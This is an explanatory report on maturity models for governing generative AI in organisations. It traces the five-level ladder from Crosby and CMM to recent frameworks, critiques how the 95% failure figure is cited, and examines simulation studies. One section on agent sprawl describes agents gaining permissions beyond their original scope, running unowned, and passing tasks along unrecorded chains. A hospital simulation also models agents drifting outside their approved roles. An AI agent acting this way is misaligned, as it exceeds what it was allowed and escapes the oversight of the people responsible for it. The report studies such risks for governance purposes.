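# Governance maturity models for generative AI in organisations: policies, audit trails, responsibility and the evidence that they matter

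## What governance maturity models measure and where their five levels come from

A governance maturity model ranks an organisation by how developed, consistent and well-evidenced its governance practices are. Governance here means the rules, records and responsibilities through which an organisation controls part of its work. For generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request), an assessor checks, for example, whether staff have written rules for the software, whether anyone keeps records of its use, and who is responsible for the results. The assessor then assigns the organisation a maturity level. Most models have five levels, most commonly named initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimising.

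The literature review *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (2011) describes maturity models as accounts of "typical patterns in the development of organizational capabilities". The word "typical" rests on a large assumption, that organisations tend to improve in the same order. Mettler, who writes on such models in information systems, traces them to the 1970s and says they are used to guide improvement and to assess an organisation, either by the organisation itself or by a third party.

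### An insurer and its chatbot

Generative AI enters an organisation in several ways. Staff use chatbots in a browser. Suppliers add drafting and summarising to office software that the organisation already licenses, so a tool may arrive with an update. Agents go further and carry out tasks over many steps, such as opening a file, looking up a record and sending a message, often without a person approving each step.

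Claims staff at an imaginary insurer draft letters with a chatbot. A customer has claimed for damage from a burst pipe. The handler pastes the file notes into the chatbot and asks for a letter that accepts the claim for the floor but refuses the claim for the furniture. The draft is fluent, but it cites an exclusion that isn't in the customer's contract. The busy handler changes two sentences and sends it.

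Whether the handler broke a rule depends on the insurer's formal AI policy, if it had one. Such a policy is a written, approved set of rules on which AI tools staff may use, for what, with what data and with what checks. This insurer's policy might allow one licensed chatbot, forbid medical details in prompts and require the handler to compare every cited clause with the contract. If the handler instead used a free account on a private phone, that was shadow AI, which means staff using AI tools without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

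A check on clauses would have caught this letter, but not one that is accurate yet so intimidating that customers with poor English give up on an appeal. To catch that kind of letter, the insurer needs ethical oversight by people who regularly ask whether a use of AI treats those it affects fairly, and who have the authority to change or refuse it.

Three weeks later the customer complains. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a tool produced an output and how staff checked and used it. The audit trail consists of the stored records that make this possible: the prompt, the version of the chatbot, the draft, the handler's edits, and the name of whoever approved the letter. Without the draft, the insurer cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the exclusion or the handler added it, or which of them to correct.

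Somebody then has to act, but the head of claims, who answers to the customer, cannot change the chatbot's settings. The IT department can, but it never reads the letters. This is an accountability gap, where an organisation uses AI but nobody has both the duty to answer for it and the power to change or stop it.

Use of generative AI is trustworthy when staff check outputs and follow the data rules, the organisation finds and corrects errors, and a named person answers for the result. A maturity level describes the arrangements around that use. Organisational maturity is how developed the structures, policies and roles are, and operational maturity is how many concrete safeguards are working in the AI systems in use. An insurer with an ethics committee, a forty-page policy and a chatbot that keeps no log scores well on organisational maturity and badly on operational maturity.

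### From Crosby's grid to CMMI

The five levels come from quality control. In 1979 the American quality specialist Philip Crosby published *Quality Is Free*, a book for managers that included a grid with five stages. C2 Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid* lists the six things the grid rates: management's understanding and attitude, the status of the quality organisation, problem handling, the cost of quality as a percentage of sales, improvement actions, and a summary of the company's quality posture. A manager finds the description in each row that fits the company, and can then compare its current stage with its past and target stages.

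Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. In 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government had asked the institute for a way to assess its software contractors, and the Department of Defense sponsored the work. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out the maturity framework in June 1987. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) followed in September. The full Capability Maturity Model, or CMM, appeared in 1991.

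*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993), the institute's revision of the model, begins with a complaint about projects that ran late and doubled their budgets. Some projects in badly run organisations did succeed, but they relied on the heroic efforts of particular people, and the organisations could not repeat the success once those people left. Mature organisations could repeat their successes. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) later replaced the CMM, merging several models that had developed around it.

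| Level | Crosby's grid | CMM | CMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncertainty | Initial | Initial |
| 2 | Awakening | Repeatable | Managed |
| 3 | Enlightenment | Defined | Defined |
| 4 | Wisdom | Managed | Quantitatively Managed |
| 5 | Certainty | Optimizing | Optimizing |

In Crosby's grid, a company starts with no organised approach to quality. At Awakening, it realises that quality matters and makes its first efforts. At Enlightenment, it adopts a systematic approach. At Wisdom, according to CIO Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid (QMMG)*, quality management becomes part of every business process. At Certainty, the company prevents nearly all its problems.

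The CMM defines its steps more exactly. An organisation moves from Initial to Repeatable when its project managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat an earlier success on similar work. It reaches Defined when it writes down one standard process and every project follows an approved version of it. It reaches Managed when it collects detailed measures of process and product quality and uses them to control both. It reaches Optimizing when it uses those measures, and trials of new ideas, to keep changing the process.

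CMMI keeps the sequence. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* describes level 1 as unpredictable and reactive, level 2 as bringing planning and control to each project, level 3 as bringing standards for the whole organisation, level 4 as adding predictable numerical objectives, and level 5 as adding continuous improvement and the ability to respond to change. The current version also has a level 0, Incomplete, at which work may or may not get finished. "Managed" is the fourth level of the CMM but the second of CMMI, so a firm's report of a "managed" level is ambiguous unless it names the model.

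At the insurer, level 1 means that each handler uses the chatbot as he or she sees fit. At level 2 the motor claims team has a repeatable checking routine, while the home claims team has a different one. At level 3 both follow a company policy. At level 4 the insurer knows how many letters in a thousand contain a wrong clause, and at level 5 it uses that figure to change the prompts, the training or the tool. The levels are easy to apply to a particular organisation, which may be one reason there are so many maturity models. Maier, Moultrie and Clarkson, in *Assessing organizational capabilities*, reviewed 24 maturity grids and found that people very often develop them from scratch, and that grids with the same structure may differ in content. Level 3 on one grid may therefore be unlike level 3 on another.

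### What comes along with the ladder

Borrowing the five levels also means borrowing some claims about how organisations work. The first is that each level rests on the one below, so Paulk and colleagues call it counterproductive to skip levels. For example, an organisation that gathers statistics before it has a common process cannot interpret them, since every project has measured something different. The same would happen at the insurer if one team counted every edited draft as an error and another counted only wrong clauses. An organisation can benefit from trying a higher-level practice early, but a practice without its foundation tends to fail under pressure. At an insurer, checking might stop in the week after a storm, when thousands of claims arrive.

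Each maturity level is also a forecast of an organisation's results. Paulk and colleagues call the results an organisation can expect from its process its capability, and the results it actually gets its performance. In their example of ten projects of the same size, all due on 1 May, the average delivery date should move closer to 1 May as maturity rises, the dates should vary less, and the targets themselves should improve, with shorter schedules and lower costs. Researchers have since tested that forecast in outcome studies. In 1993 there was little evidence for the upper levels. The CMM describes levels 4 and 5 as "relatively unknown territory", with too few examples to generalise from, so the institute defined them largely by analogy with other industries.

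The CMM also describes large contractors on big government projects, and Paulk and colleagues ask anyone applying it elsewhere to use professional judgement. They allow several years for the move from level 1 to level 2 and about two years for each later step. On that schedule, an insurer that took up chatbots in early 2023 would hardly be past level 2 at the end of 2026. Rules for drafting letters may well be quicker to build than a software engineering process, but a firm that already reports level 4 or 5 for generative AI is either moving much faster than the defence contractors did or being assessed against easier criteria. Critics who have studied organisations from the inside doubt that a single sequence of levels fits them at all.

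### Turning ratings into a level

Assessors usually rate several areas of an organisation and combine the ratings, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the ratings themselves. An assessor might give the insurer 4 for policy, data rules, ethical oversight and its audit trail, but 1 for responsibility, because nobody has both the duty and the power to act on the chatbot.

In a staged model, an organisation reaches a level only when every area has reached it. Its overall level therefore equals its lowest rating, which puts the insurer at level 1. Averaging the five ratings is simpler, but it would give 3.4 (17 divided by 5) and place the insurer past "defined", level 3.

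A second insurer with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 also averages 3.4, but its staged level is 3, two levels above the first insurer's.

The CMM is staged in a slightly different way. It assigns each of its 18 "key process areas" to a single level, and an assessor judges whether the organisation satisfies each area's goals. Six areas belong to level 2: requirements management, project planning, project tracking, subcontract management, quality assurance and configuration management (control over versions of the work). An organisation that satisfies only five of the six stays at level 1, even if it satisfies areas at higher levels.

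The argument for staging is that some gaps make strengths elsewhere useless. The first insurer's audit trail may show clearly that the chatbot invents exclusions, but the record does no good if nobody can change the chatbot. The drawback is that a staged level does not rise when an organisation improves in only four areas out of five. An average rises with that progress, but it can also hide the missing fifth area. The CMM's levels are also ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between levels. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and nothing in the definitions supports that.

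The ratings can also be kept separate. *Development of a design audit tool for SMEs* (Moultrie, Clarkson and Probert, 2007) observes that maturity grids of Crosby's type generally do not add the scores into one overall level. The reader sees all the ratings, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and can tell which area is weak. CMMI does something similar by giving individual practice areas separate "capability levels" alongside its overall levels.

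### Who does the rating

In a self-assessment, an organisation rates itself, usually by filling in a questionnaire, whereas in an appraisal, in the strict sense, an outside assessor rates it using evidence. The same insurer can receive quite different ratings from the two methods.

Moultrie and colleagues regard yes-or-no questions as the weakest form, because they give little idea of what good practice looks like and people interpret them in widely different ways. A manager asked "Do staff check AI-drafted letters?" may say yes because they have written a policy requiring it. A maturity grid instead describes each level, from "some handlers check some letters" to "a second person compares every clause with the contract and records the result". This makes scoring more objective, although the scorer may still be the person who wrote the policy.

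An outside assessor would ask to see the letters. In the method that Paulk and colleagues describe, a trained team uses the questionnaire answers only to decide where to look. It then visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents, lists its findings, and draws up a profile of the areas that the organisation has and has not satisfied. If such a team took forty of the insurer's March letters and found a record of a check for twenty-two, the "yes" on the questionnaire would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. The Software Engineering Institute had this problem with its first questionnaire, from 1987, which too many users mistook for the model itself.

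CMMI later built the distinction into its rules. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training, Module 8* (2006) lists three classes of appraisal. Class A is the only one that may produce a rating, and it needs a team of at least four under a qualified lead appraiser, with evidence from both documents and interviews. Class B needs two people, while class C needs only one, who may rely on documents or interviews alone. A firm could still learn something useful from either. Under these rules, a questionnaire filled in by one manager could not produce a maturity level.

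Outside appraisals have weaknesses too. Paulk and colleagues distinguish assessments, in which a team helps an organisation find its faults, from evaluations, in which a buyer decides whom to hire. Staff have a reason to admit problems in an assessment, but to keep quiet about them in an evaluation because their employer wants the contract. Two appraisals of the same firm can also give different results because one covered a whole division and the other a single product line. Stoiber, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Your Maturity Assessment Alive*, point out that most assessment methods give only a snapshot. An insurer's appraisal could therefore be out of date within a month if its supplier replaced the model behind its chatbot.

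Even a careful appraisal leaves open whether a higher level means more trustworthy use. A software contractor knows when a project is late, but the insurer does not know how many of its letters cite an exclusion that does not exist unless somebody counts them. Some differences between levels are also true by definition. If an organisation earns level 3 by naming a responsible person, then every level 3 organisation has one, and no study is needed to show it. A real test would sample letters from insurers at different levels and count the wrong clauses, the leaked personal details and the errors that someone found and corrected, before looking at the maturity scores.

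## Models built from theory and expert judgement

Designers of maturity models for generative AI have to decide which practices belong at which level. So far, most have based these decisions on the literature, expert opinion or their own experience, rather than on observing many organisations for years to see which practices tend to be adopted together.

Kabir built the GenAI Governance Maturity Model from the literature in *Governing Generative AI at Scale*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on AI Research. In Kabir's view, fixed rules suit predictable software, but generative AI produces new output every time, and its behaviour can change after an organisation has bought it. Kabir concludes that governance has to be a skill that the organisation keeps practising and revising. The model ranks organisations by how far they have developed that skill.

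### Kabir's domains, capabilities and stages

The maturity model covers three domains. One is model stewardship, the care of the AI model from purchase to retirement. Before buying its chatbot, the insurer would read the licence terms and ask what data the supplier had trained it on and which safety features it has. If the insurer then fine-tuned the chatbot (trained it further) on old claims letters, it would need rules on which letters it could use. Kabir would also want experienced claims staff involved to spot bias early. The insurer would then audit the chatbot regularly, because a model's behaviour can drift.

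Operational alignment covers everyday use. Handlers need rules for when to trust a draft, when to question it and when to override it. They also need a simple way to report an invented exclusion, and someone who will act on the report. Kabir wants approval steps and monitoring inside the software people already use, and training that teaches staff to notice risks as well as write good prompts.

Strategic guardrails are the policies, structures and values that the organisation's leaders set. They include bias audits, compliance with laws and standards, and an ethics review board or "AI use council", which turns principles into policy and decides hard cases. Kabir adds "trajectory alignment", which means preparing for what AI may become, such as systems that design new AI models by themselves, though this is far removed from the everyday work of, for example, a claims department.

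Four capabilities apply across the domains: intentionality, integrity, evolvability and reflexivity. Kabir explains them mostly by comparing the lowest maturity level with the highest. An organisation gains intentionality when it chooses models for particular purposes instead of using whatever tools are available. It gains integrity when it looks for bias throughout a model's life instead of waiting for a complaint. Reflexive governance means that an organisation constantly monitors, assesses and adapts its own practices. Kabir does not define evolvability, and it is hard to distinguish from reflexivity.

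The five stages are as follows.

1. Ad hoc / experimental. Teams try tools on their own, often for low-stakes tasks, and write little down. The organisation has no formal governance and no central list of the models in use. Most staff probably know of no rules on acceptable use.
2. Awareness / initiation. A minor incident or pressure from a regulator has started a conversation. A team drafts policies, informal working groups meet, and somebody begins a register of models, which is likely to be incomplete. Training is optional, and the legal, IT and ethics departments tend to discuss the subject separately.
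3. Defined / developing. The organisation formalises its core policies and communicates them to staff. New models go through a formal approval process. For riskier uses, a person has to check the output or approve it (a "human in the loop"). The first bias audits or monitoring dashboards appear. The organisation still applies its rules unevenly, mostly to a few high-risk uses.
4. Managed / integrated. Governance is part of ordinary work. The organisation manages models from start to finish, updates its processes in response to feedback, makes AI training mandatory and uses platforms with controls built in.
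5. Optimized / reflexive. The organisation anticipates problems and adjusts as new AI capabilities appear. It runs sandboxes (isolated environments for risky experiments) and red teaming (deliberate attacks on its own systems to find faults). Dedicated teams build controls into systems from the start, and the organisation often helps to shape public policy on AI.

An assessor could check much of stages 3 and 4 from documents and interviews, for example whether training is mandatory. Stage 5 is harder to check. Kabir describes it as a kind of "epistemic coherence", in which the organisation's understanding of AI, its ethical principles and its governance stay constantly aligned, and an assessor could not tell from any file whether an insurer had that. It is also not obvious why an insurer that checks every letter should have to influence public policy before it counts as fully mature.

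The model is also less detailed than its structure suggests. Covering every combination of its three domains, four capabilities and five stages would take sixty descriptions, but Kabir gives one paragraph for each stage and a few examples of how the capabilities develop. Two assessors who filled in the rest themselves could easily disagree.

Kabir's order of stages draws on dynamic capabilities, a management theory developed by the economist David Teece. The theory holds that firms survive change by sensing threats and opportunities, seizing the opportunities, and transforming themselves. Kabir matches sensing to stage 2, seizing to stage 3 and transforming to stage 4, but later treats these activities as part of a loop that an organisation repeats. If they form a loop, a stage 4 insurer must still sense new risks, and the theory gives little reason to think that the stages come in this order.

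### Ladders from the Open Data Institute, IBM and the Software Engineering Institute

The Open Data Institute's *Data Ethics Maturity Model* is for any organisation that collects, uses or shares data, with or without AI. Much of it applies to the insurer's chatbot, because putting a customer's medical details in a prompt is a use of data. Organisations rate themselves on the usual five levels, from initial to optimising, across six themes: governance and oversight, skills, risk processes, funding and procurement, engagement with staff and the people affected, and legal compliance.

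The Open Data Institute's descriptions are more concrete than Kabir's. On procurement, for example, an organisation at level 1 has nothing in its contracts about ethical data practices. At level 3 it tailors individual contracts where a project needs it, and at level 4 every contract has standard wording. These contract terms matter to an insurer that buys its chatbot from a supplier. The Open Data Institute also accepts that level 2 or 3 may be enough in some situations, whereas Kabir presents stage 5 as the top of a progression.

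IBM, which sells AI software, published its Maturity Model for GenAI Adoption in 2023. Its table of five phases has a column for "governance maturity". An organisation has no governance of its AI systems at phase 1, some policies at phase 2, a common set of metrics at phase 3, automated validation and monitoring at phase 4, and fully automated governance at phase 5.

IBM and Kabir define the highest level of maturity differently. In IBM's phase 5, governance is automated, while in Kabir's stage 5, people experiment, attack their own systems and reconsider the rules. Automation would help the insurer a good deal with invented exclusions, because software can compare each cited clause with the contract. It would help much less with the accurate but intimidating letter, because somebody has to decide what counts as unfair pressure on a customer before software can look for it.

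The Software Engineering Institute, where Humphrey's framework for software contractors became the CMM, released an AI Adoption Maturity Model with the consulting firm Accenture in June 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework* lists five levels (exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready) and eight dimensions. Four dimensions concern the organisation: strategy, people and culture, the redesign of work, and risk and governance. The other four concern technology: data, building AI systems, running them day to day, and suppliers and partners. Fernandez (2026), in *What It Takes to Scale AI*, explains that under risk and governance an assessor looks for clearly defined accountability for AI decisions, ownership of data and responsibility for the risk of failure. Fernandez, who writes for a training company owned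 by Accenture, describes the model as a way to find gaps rather than to earn a certificate.

### Why adoption needs a separate scale

Three of these models have "adoption" in their purpose or their name, and an organisation can adopt a lot of AI while governing it badly. The clearest example of an adoption model is *Levels in the generative AI maturity model*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which has four levels. At "envision", people attend workshops and look for possible uses. At "experiment", small teams run pilots. At "launch", the organisation releases a few applications for real work, and at "scale" it releases many across its departments and builds shared components for them.

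A hypothetical retailer has thirty generative AI applications, and its departments reuse each other's components, but nobody checks the product descriptions that the software writes. A small hospital has one application, which its doctors use to summarise referral letters. A doctor compares each summary with the original, signs it and files both. The retailer is well on its way to "scale", the top level. The hospital could hardly get past "launch", however good its checks are, because it doesn't want a second application, yet any sensible governance scale would rank it above the retailer.

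AWS says that no level of its model is inherently better than another and that an organisation may be at different levels in different respects, but it still ties governance practices to the spread of the technology. An organisation sets up governance frameworks at level 2 and implements policies on risk and responsible AI at level 3, when its first applications go live. It waits until level 4 to formalise a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. An organisation that followed the levels literally would have several applications dealing with customers before it had finished documenting who was accountable for them.

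A firm that piloted a version of CMMI for AI gives the opposite advice in a case study from ISACA, the association of IT auditors. It recommends setting a clear AI use policy and technical limits before an organisation expands its use, and warns against confusing adoption with maturity. This is one firm's experience, but it fits the insurer's situation, because unclear responsibility does less harm in a pilot with ten letters than in a department that sends thousands.

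IBM's model mixes the two scales, because its phases also rise with technical ambition. Organisations use generic models at phase 1, and by phase 5 they build and run models across several environments. At the top they may also create a model from scratch, though an insurer can check its letters without creating its own model.

### Where each practice first appears

The table gives the level at which an organisation first needs each of four practices. The Software Engineering Institute's model has no column because Carnegie Mellon's announcement does not link practices to the model's levels.

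| Practice | Kabir (5 stages) | IBM (5 phases) | Open Data Institute (5 levels) | AWS (4 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 3 (drafts at 2) | 2 ("some" policies) | 3 | 3 |
| Ethics body | At no stage, though Kabir calls for one elsewhere | None (a "focus on ethics" at 3) | 5 | None |
| Audit trail | None (first dashboards at 3) | None (automated monitoring at 4, prompt monitoring at 5) | None (performance monitoring at 4) | None (performance tracking at 3) |
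| Named responsibilities | At no stage, though Kabir calls for them elsewhere | None | 3 | 4 |

The designers roughly agree about policy, which arrives at level 2 or 3 in every model. They agree on little else.

Only the Open Data Institute assigns the ethics body to a level, and it chose the highest. Its reason may be that the committee decides questions affecting the whole organisation, which come up once the organisation has common rules. Kabir's account suggests that the body is needed earlier. If an ethics board turns principles into policy, it has to exist before the policy is finished, which means by stage 3. Kabir also insists that the board needs real authority beyond an advisory role. Kabir's stage descriptions include none of this, so an organisation could match stage 4 without an ethics body.

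The models also differ on when an organisation should assign responsibility. The Open Data Institute expects clear responsibility for data ethics, with support from senior managers, at level 3. AWS expects the full responsibility matrix only at its top level. Kabir writes that decision rights should go to the people closest to the technology, with clear lines of accountability, but does not say by what stage an organisation should have arranged this. In *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) reviewed governance frameworks for Canada's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, and reported that many do not make clear who is accountable for governance work. They propose separate duties for the board, heads of business units and the people who run the systems, but do not set maturity levels.

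The most serious omission is the audit trail, which does not appear by name in any of the four models. All four include monitoring, but an organisation that monitors its chatbot may keep only totals. A dashboard can show the insurer that 3% of drafts contained a wrong clause in March, but when the customer with the burst pipe complains, the insurer needs the prompt, the draft and the edits for that one letter. It could therefore reach quite a high level in any of these models and still be unable to answer the complaint.

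### The insurer on two ladders

Suppose the insurer has approved an AI policy and told all its staff about it. New tools go through a formal approval process, and handlers must check each letter against the contract before sending it. The chatbot logs prompts and drafts for the motor team but not for the home team.

In Kabir's model this insurer is at stage 3. It has communicated its policy, has an approval process, and has a person check the riskier output. Kabir expects uneven practice at this stage. The missing logs don't affect this rating, and the descriptions of higher stages don't mention logs either. To reach stage 4 the insurer would work on mandatory training and on managing its chatbot from purchase to retirement.

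The same insurer is at phase 2 in IBM's governance column. It has policies, but phase 3 requires a common set of metrics, and the insurer cannot count wrong clauses in home claims letters it didn't keep. The missing logs therefore affect its phase, but only indirectly.

The results differ by one level because the logs are incomplete. The gap widens if an assessor uses the rest of IBM's model. The insurer has organisation-wide standards and established governance, which IBM lists as characteristics of phase 3, but it also uses an unmodified chatbot from a supplier, which fits phase 1. It could therefore be placed in phase 1, 2 or 3, depending on the column, and IBM gives no rule for combining the columns. Under a staged reading, in which the lowest rating decides, the insurer would be in phase 1 because of how it bought its chatbot, which has no bearing on how well it governs.

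The insurer's accountability gap does not affect its rating under Kabir's stages or IBM's phases. On the Open Data Institute's governance theme, however, an assessor who required every item would keep the insurer at level 2 until somebody had clear responsibility.

This spread may reflect a general fault in maturity ladders. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of AI in software engineering, reports that organisations often show several kinds of practice at once in different systems, rather than the steady progress along one line that a single ladder would predict. At the insurer, a single score for the whole company would hide the difference between the motor and home teams, only one of which can reconstruct its letters.

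### Do 95% of AI projects fail through poor governance?

To support the case for governance, Kabir writes that a study by MIT Sloan and the Boston Consulting Group found that 95% of enterprise AI projects fail, and that the cause is poor governance rather than technical weakness. Kabir cites an August 2025 Forbes article for this claim.

The figure almost certainly comes from a different source. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) and Fortune (2025) both trace it to a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, and neither names MIT Sloan or the Boston Consulting Group as its source.

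MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) draws on interviews and surveys covering 52 organisations and on an analysis of 300 public AI projects. The report uses its 95% figure to mean different things: the share of organisations that get no return from generative AI, the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss, and the "failure rate" of AI tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task. The researchers break the failure rate down by stage. 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production.

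Of every 100 organisations, 40 never evaluated a task-specific AI tool, so they should not be counted as failures. Twenty ran a pilot, and 5 of those went on to production, a success rate of one in four. With general chatbots, about 83% of pilots led to implementation. The researchers counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They describe the figures as directionally accurate because they come from interviews, not company accounts.

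Kabir's summary also differs from the account of the causes given by MIT NANDA, which blames a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not remember feedback, adapt to their setting or fit into existing work. The researchers say it is a myth that model quality, legal issues, data and risk hold AI back. Kabir is right that they do not blame model quality and that fitting AI into existing workflows is important, but they do not identify poor governance as the cause.

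Part of the report comes close to governance. The researchers also call organisational design the dominant barrier, which is hard to reconcile with their account of the learning gap. They found that companies succeeded when they let line managers choose and introduce tools but kept clear accountability for the results. This supports Kabir's advice to give decision rights to those closest to the technology. It fits poorly with stage 3 of the maturity model, which includes a formal approval process, because the successful buyers did not wait for central approval. The researchers also treat shadow AI as a useful guide to which tools work, whereas governance models normally treat it as a sign of low maturity.

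Money and productivity are also the wrong outcomes for this purpose. The insurer's chatbot would belong to the successful 5% if it saved a million pounds a year, even if it sent out letters with invented exclusions, while an accurate chatbot that saved nothing would belong to the 95%. The researchers also had an interest in their diagnosis, because they recommend AI agents with lasting memory and name their own project's technology among the systems that will supply it.

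The number is widely cited. Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the Software Engineering Institute's model opens with the claim that 95% of companies report little or no return. SEI Podcasts, the institute's own series, attributes the figure to MIT and blames the low returns on mismatched expectations and poor implementation. The institute's reading is closer to the original than Kabir's, but it is still a broad conclusion to draw from 52 organisations.

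### What a sound model needs

In *Developing Maturity Models for IT Management*, Becker, Knackstedt and Pöppelbuß (2009) set out eight requirements for designing a maturity model. More than a hundred models already existed for IT management, but few of their designers had fully documented how they made them. Becker and colleagues ask the designer to compare the new model with existing ones, develop it in repeated rounds, evaluate it, use several research methods, show that the problem it addresses matters, define that problem, present the results in a form that suits the users, and document the whole process. They also say the designer should be ready to withdraw the model if the evaluation goes badly.

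Pöppelbuß and Röglinger (2011), in *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?*, focus more on the finished model. They argue that every model should state its purpose and intended users, define its terms, and disclose how far it has been tested. A model that describes an organisation's present state also needs an assessment method and criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way. If the model is meant to guide improvement, it needs specific actions for each level and a way to choose among them.

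Kabir first divides governance into the three domains, using guidance on AI risk such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Kabir then derives the four capabilities from management theory, and finally combines the domains and capabilities into the maturity model. Kabir explains the method more fully than many designers do, but does not say how many works the review covered or how they were chosen, so nobody could repeat the review.

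Kabir also doesn't compare the model with earlier ones. Kabir writes that the stages draw on existing IT maturity models, but the reference list contains none. The last three stages are called Defined, Managed and Optimized, as in the CMM. The stages probably came first and the theory was fitted to them, which is a weak basis for claiming that organisations develop in this order. Kabir lists the lack of new empirical validation as a primary limitation. Without the 95% claim, the paper has no figures linking better governance to better results. It does cite a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose governance grew from scattered experiments into a formal process, but one company cannot establish a general sequence.

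Other models also rely heavily on opinion. *The AI ethics maturity model* (Krijger, Thuis and colleagues, 2022) is an opinion paper. IBM adapted its own 2020 framework and aligned it with its product architecture. IBM's model recommends actions for each phase, as Pöppelbuß and Röglinger would want, but assessors must decide how many policies satisfy a criterion such as "some AI policies".

The Open Data Institute also built on its own earlier work, including a worksheet for finding ethical problems in a single project. Its model has the better assessment method, because it advises organisations to ask for evidence at each level, such as copies of policies and role descriptions. This makes it harder for a manager to award a level from memory. The model seems to have had little outside testing. Co-op's *How we helped to develop a model for data ethics* (2023) describes how the British retailer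 gave feedback on the model and then became the first organisation to assess itself with it. Having helped with the design, Co-op was well placed to judge whether the questions made sense, but less likely to find that the whole idea was wrong.

The Software Engineering Institute comes closest to meeting Becker and colleagues' requirements. Its team reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts and analyzed about three dozen models in depth. They found that most of the earlier models had no clear way of measuring maturity and no proof that they worked. The team also interviewed about 25 executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and piloted its own model in several Fortune 500 companies. According to Fernandez, the team incorporated the pilot findings into the model before releasing it.

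The pilots tested whether companies could use the model and whether they found it helpful. The first was in the IT department of Accenture, which sells advice on AI. A manager at a Bosch subsidiary that took part said the assessment had confirmed that the company was moving in the right direction and had helped it plan its investments. Neither Carnegie Mellon's announcement nor Fernandez's article reports whether companies at higher levels made fewer mistakes. Researchers have begun to collect data on other maturity models, using a company survey for one from Stanford and Accenture and simulations for the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model.

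## Simulations and repeated ratings

The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model is meant for organisations that run AI agents. Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, designed it to limit agent sprawl, the uncontrolled spread of redundant, conflicting or ungoverned agents across a business. Acharya names five patterns of sprawl. At the insurer they might look like this:

- Functional duplication. The motor and home teams each set up an agent that drafts the same kind of letter.
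- Shadow agents. A handler connects an agent to the claims inbox without telling the IT department.
- Orphaned agents. The manager who set up an agent leaves, and it keeps running with nobody in charge of it.
- Permission creep. An agent that could once only read claim files can now approve payments too.
- Unmonitored delegation chains. One agent passes a task to another, which passes it on again, and nobody records what each of them did.

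The model has five levels and twelve governance domains, based on the US AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Acharya tested it with 750 simulated runs of companies, covering five business scenarios at each of the five maturity levels. That is 30 runs for each combination if Acharya divided them evenly. The outcomes included costs, risk incidents, operational efficiency and decision quality.

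Companies at levels 4 and 5 had a 94.3% lower sprawl index, 96.4% fewer risk incidents and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion than companies at level 1.

### How much of the benefit was an assumption

A simulated company at level 4 differs from one at level 1 only in the ways that the programmer has specified. Incidents fall as the level rises only if the program makes them fall, for example through a rule that a level 4 company detects nine in ten unapproved agents and a level 1 company one in ten. The program therefore almost certainly settled the direction of Acharya's result before the first run, and the size of the result depends on the settings for each level. Problems that real companies have, such as busy staff ignoring policies, appear in a simulation only if the programmer included them.

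Acharya reports p-values below 0.001 and effect sizes (Cohen's d) above 2.0 between all maturity levels. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, and 2.0 is very large. But a programmer can make almost any difference statistically significant by running the simulation more often, and the spread contains only the variation that the programmer put in. Real insurers at the same level would differ in staff, suppliers, customers and luck, so Cohen's d would probably be smaller among them even if the average benefit were the same.

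A simulation of hospitals shows the problem more clearly, because its designers published their settings. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, compared four ways of governing agents at three invented hospitals over six months, with 1,000 runs for each pairing. Every month each agent had, for example, a base chance of 8% of drifting outside its approved role and 5% of losing its owner. The researchers also set the share of such events that each kind of governance would detect, at zero for no governance, 25–50% for generic risk management and 78–92% for their own framework. They assumed their framework would work at 50% strength in the first month and 97% by the sixth.

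Those numbers largely determine the result. The framework's strength averages 78% over the six months, so it should catch 61–72% of events. In the simulation it caught 62–74%, and incidents were 56–63% lower than with no governance.

Prakash and colleagues tested their assumptions. In the worst case, with events 50% more likely and the number of agents growing twice as fast, their framework still cut incidents by 56%, against 60% under the normal settings. But those changes raise the risk for governed and ungoverned hospitals alike, so they are a weak test of whether governance works. The result was much more sensitive to the strength of the framework. When its strength stalled at about 74%, the medium-sized hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. The researchers say that a stall erases about 80% of the benefit, but their figures imply a smaller loss. If 0.111 is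 a 60% cut, the rate without governance was about 0.28, so at 0.186 the hospital would have kept about half the benefit.

They also built a four-level maturity scale. A hospital reaches level 2 only if it meets seven thresholds at once, including an incident rate of at most 0.10 per agent per month, so hospitals at level 2 have few incidents by definition. Only hospitals with the full framework reached level 2, in 18–21% of runs, and the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that the scale can distinguish kinds of governance. The evidence is weaker still because, as they explain, the alternatives fail certain thresholds structurally. The larger limitation is that nobody yet has data from hospitals that use the framework, so the researchers call their results projections.

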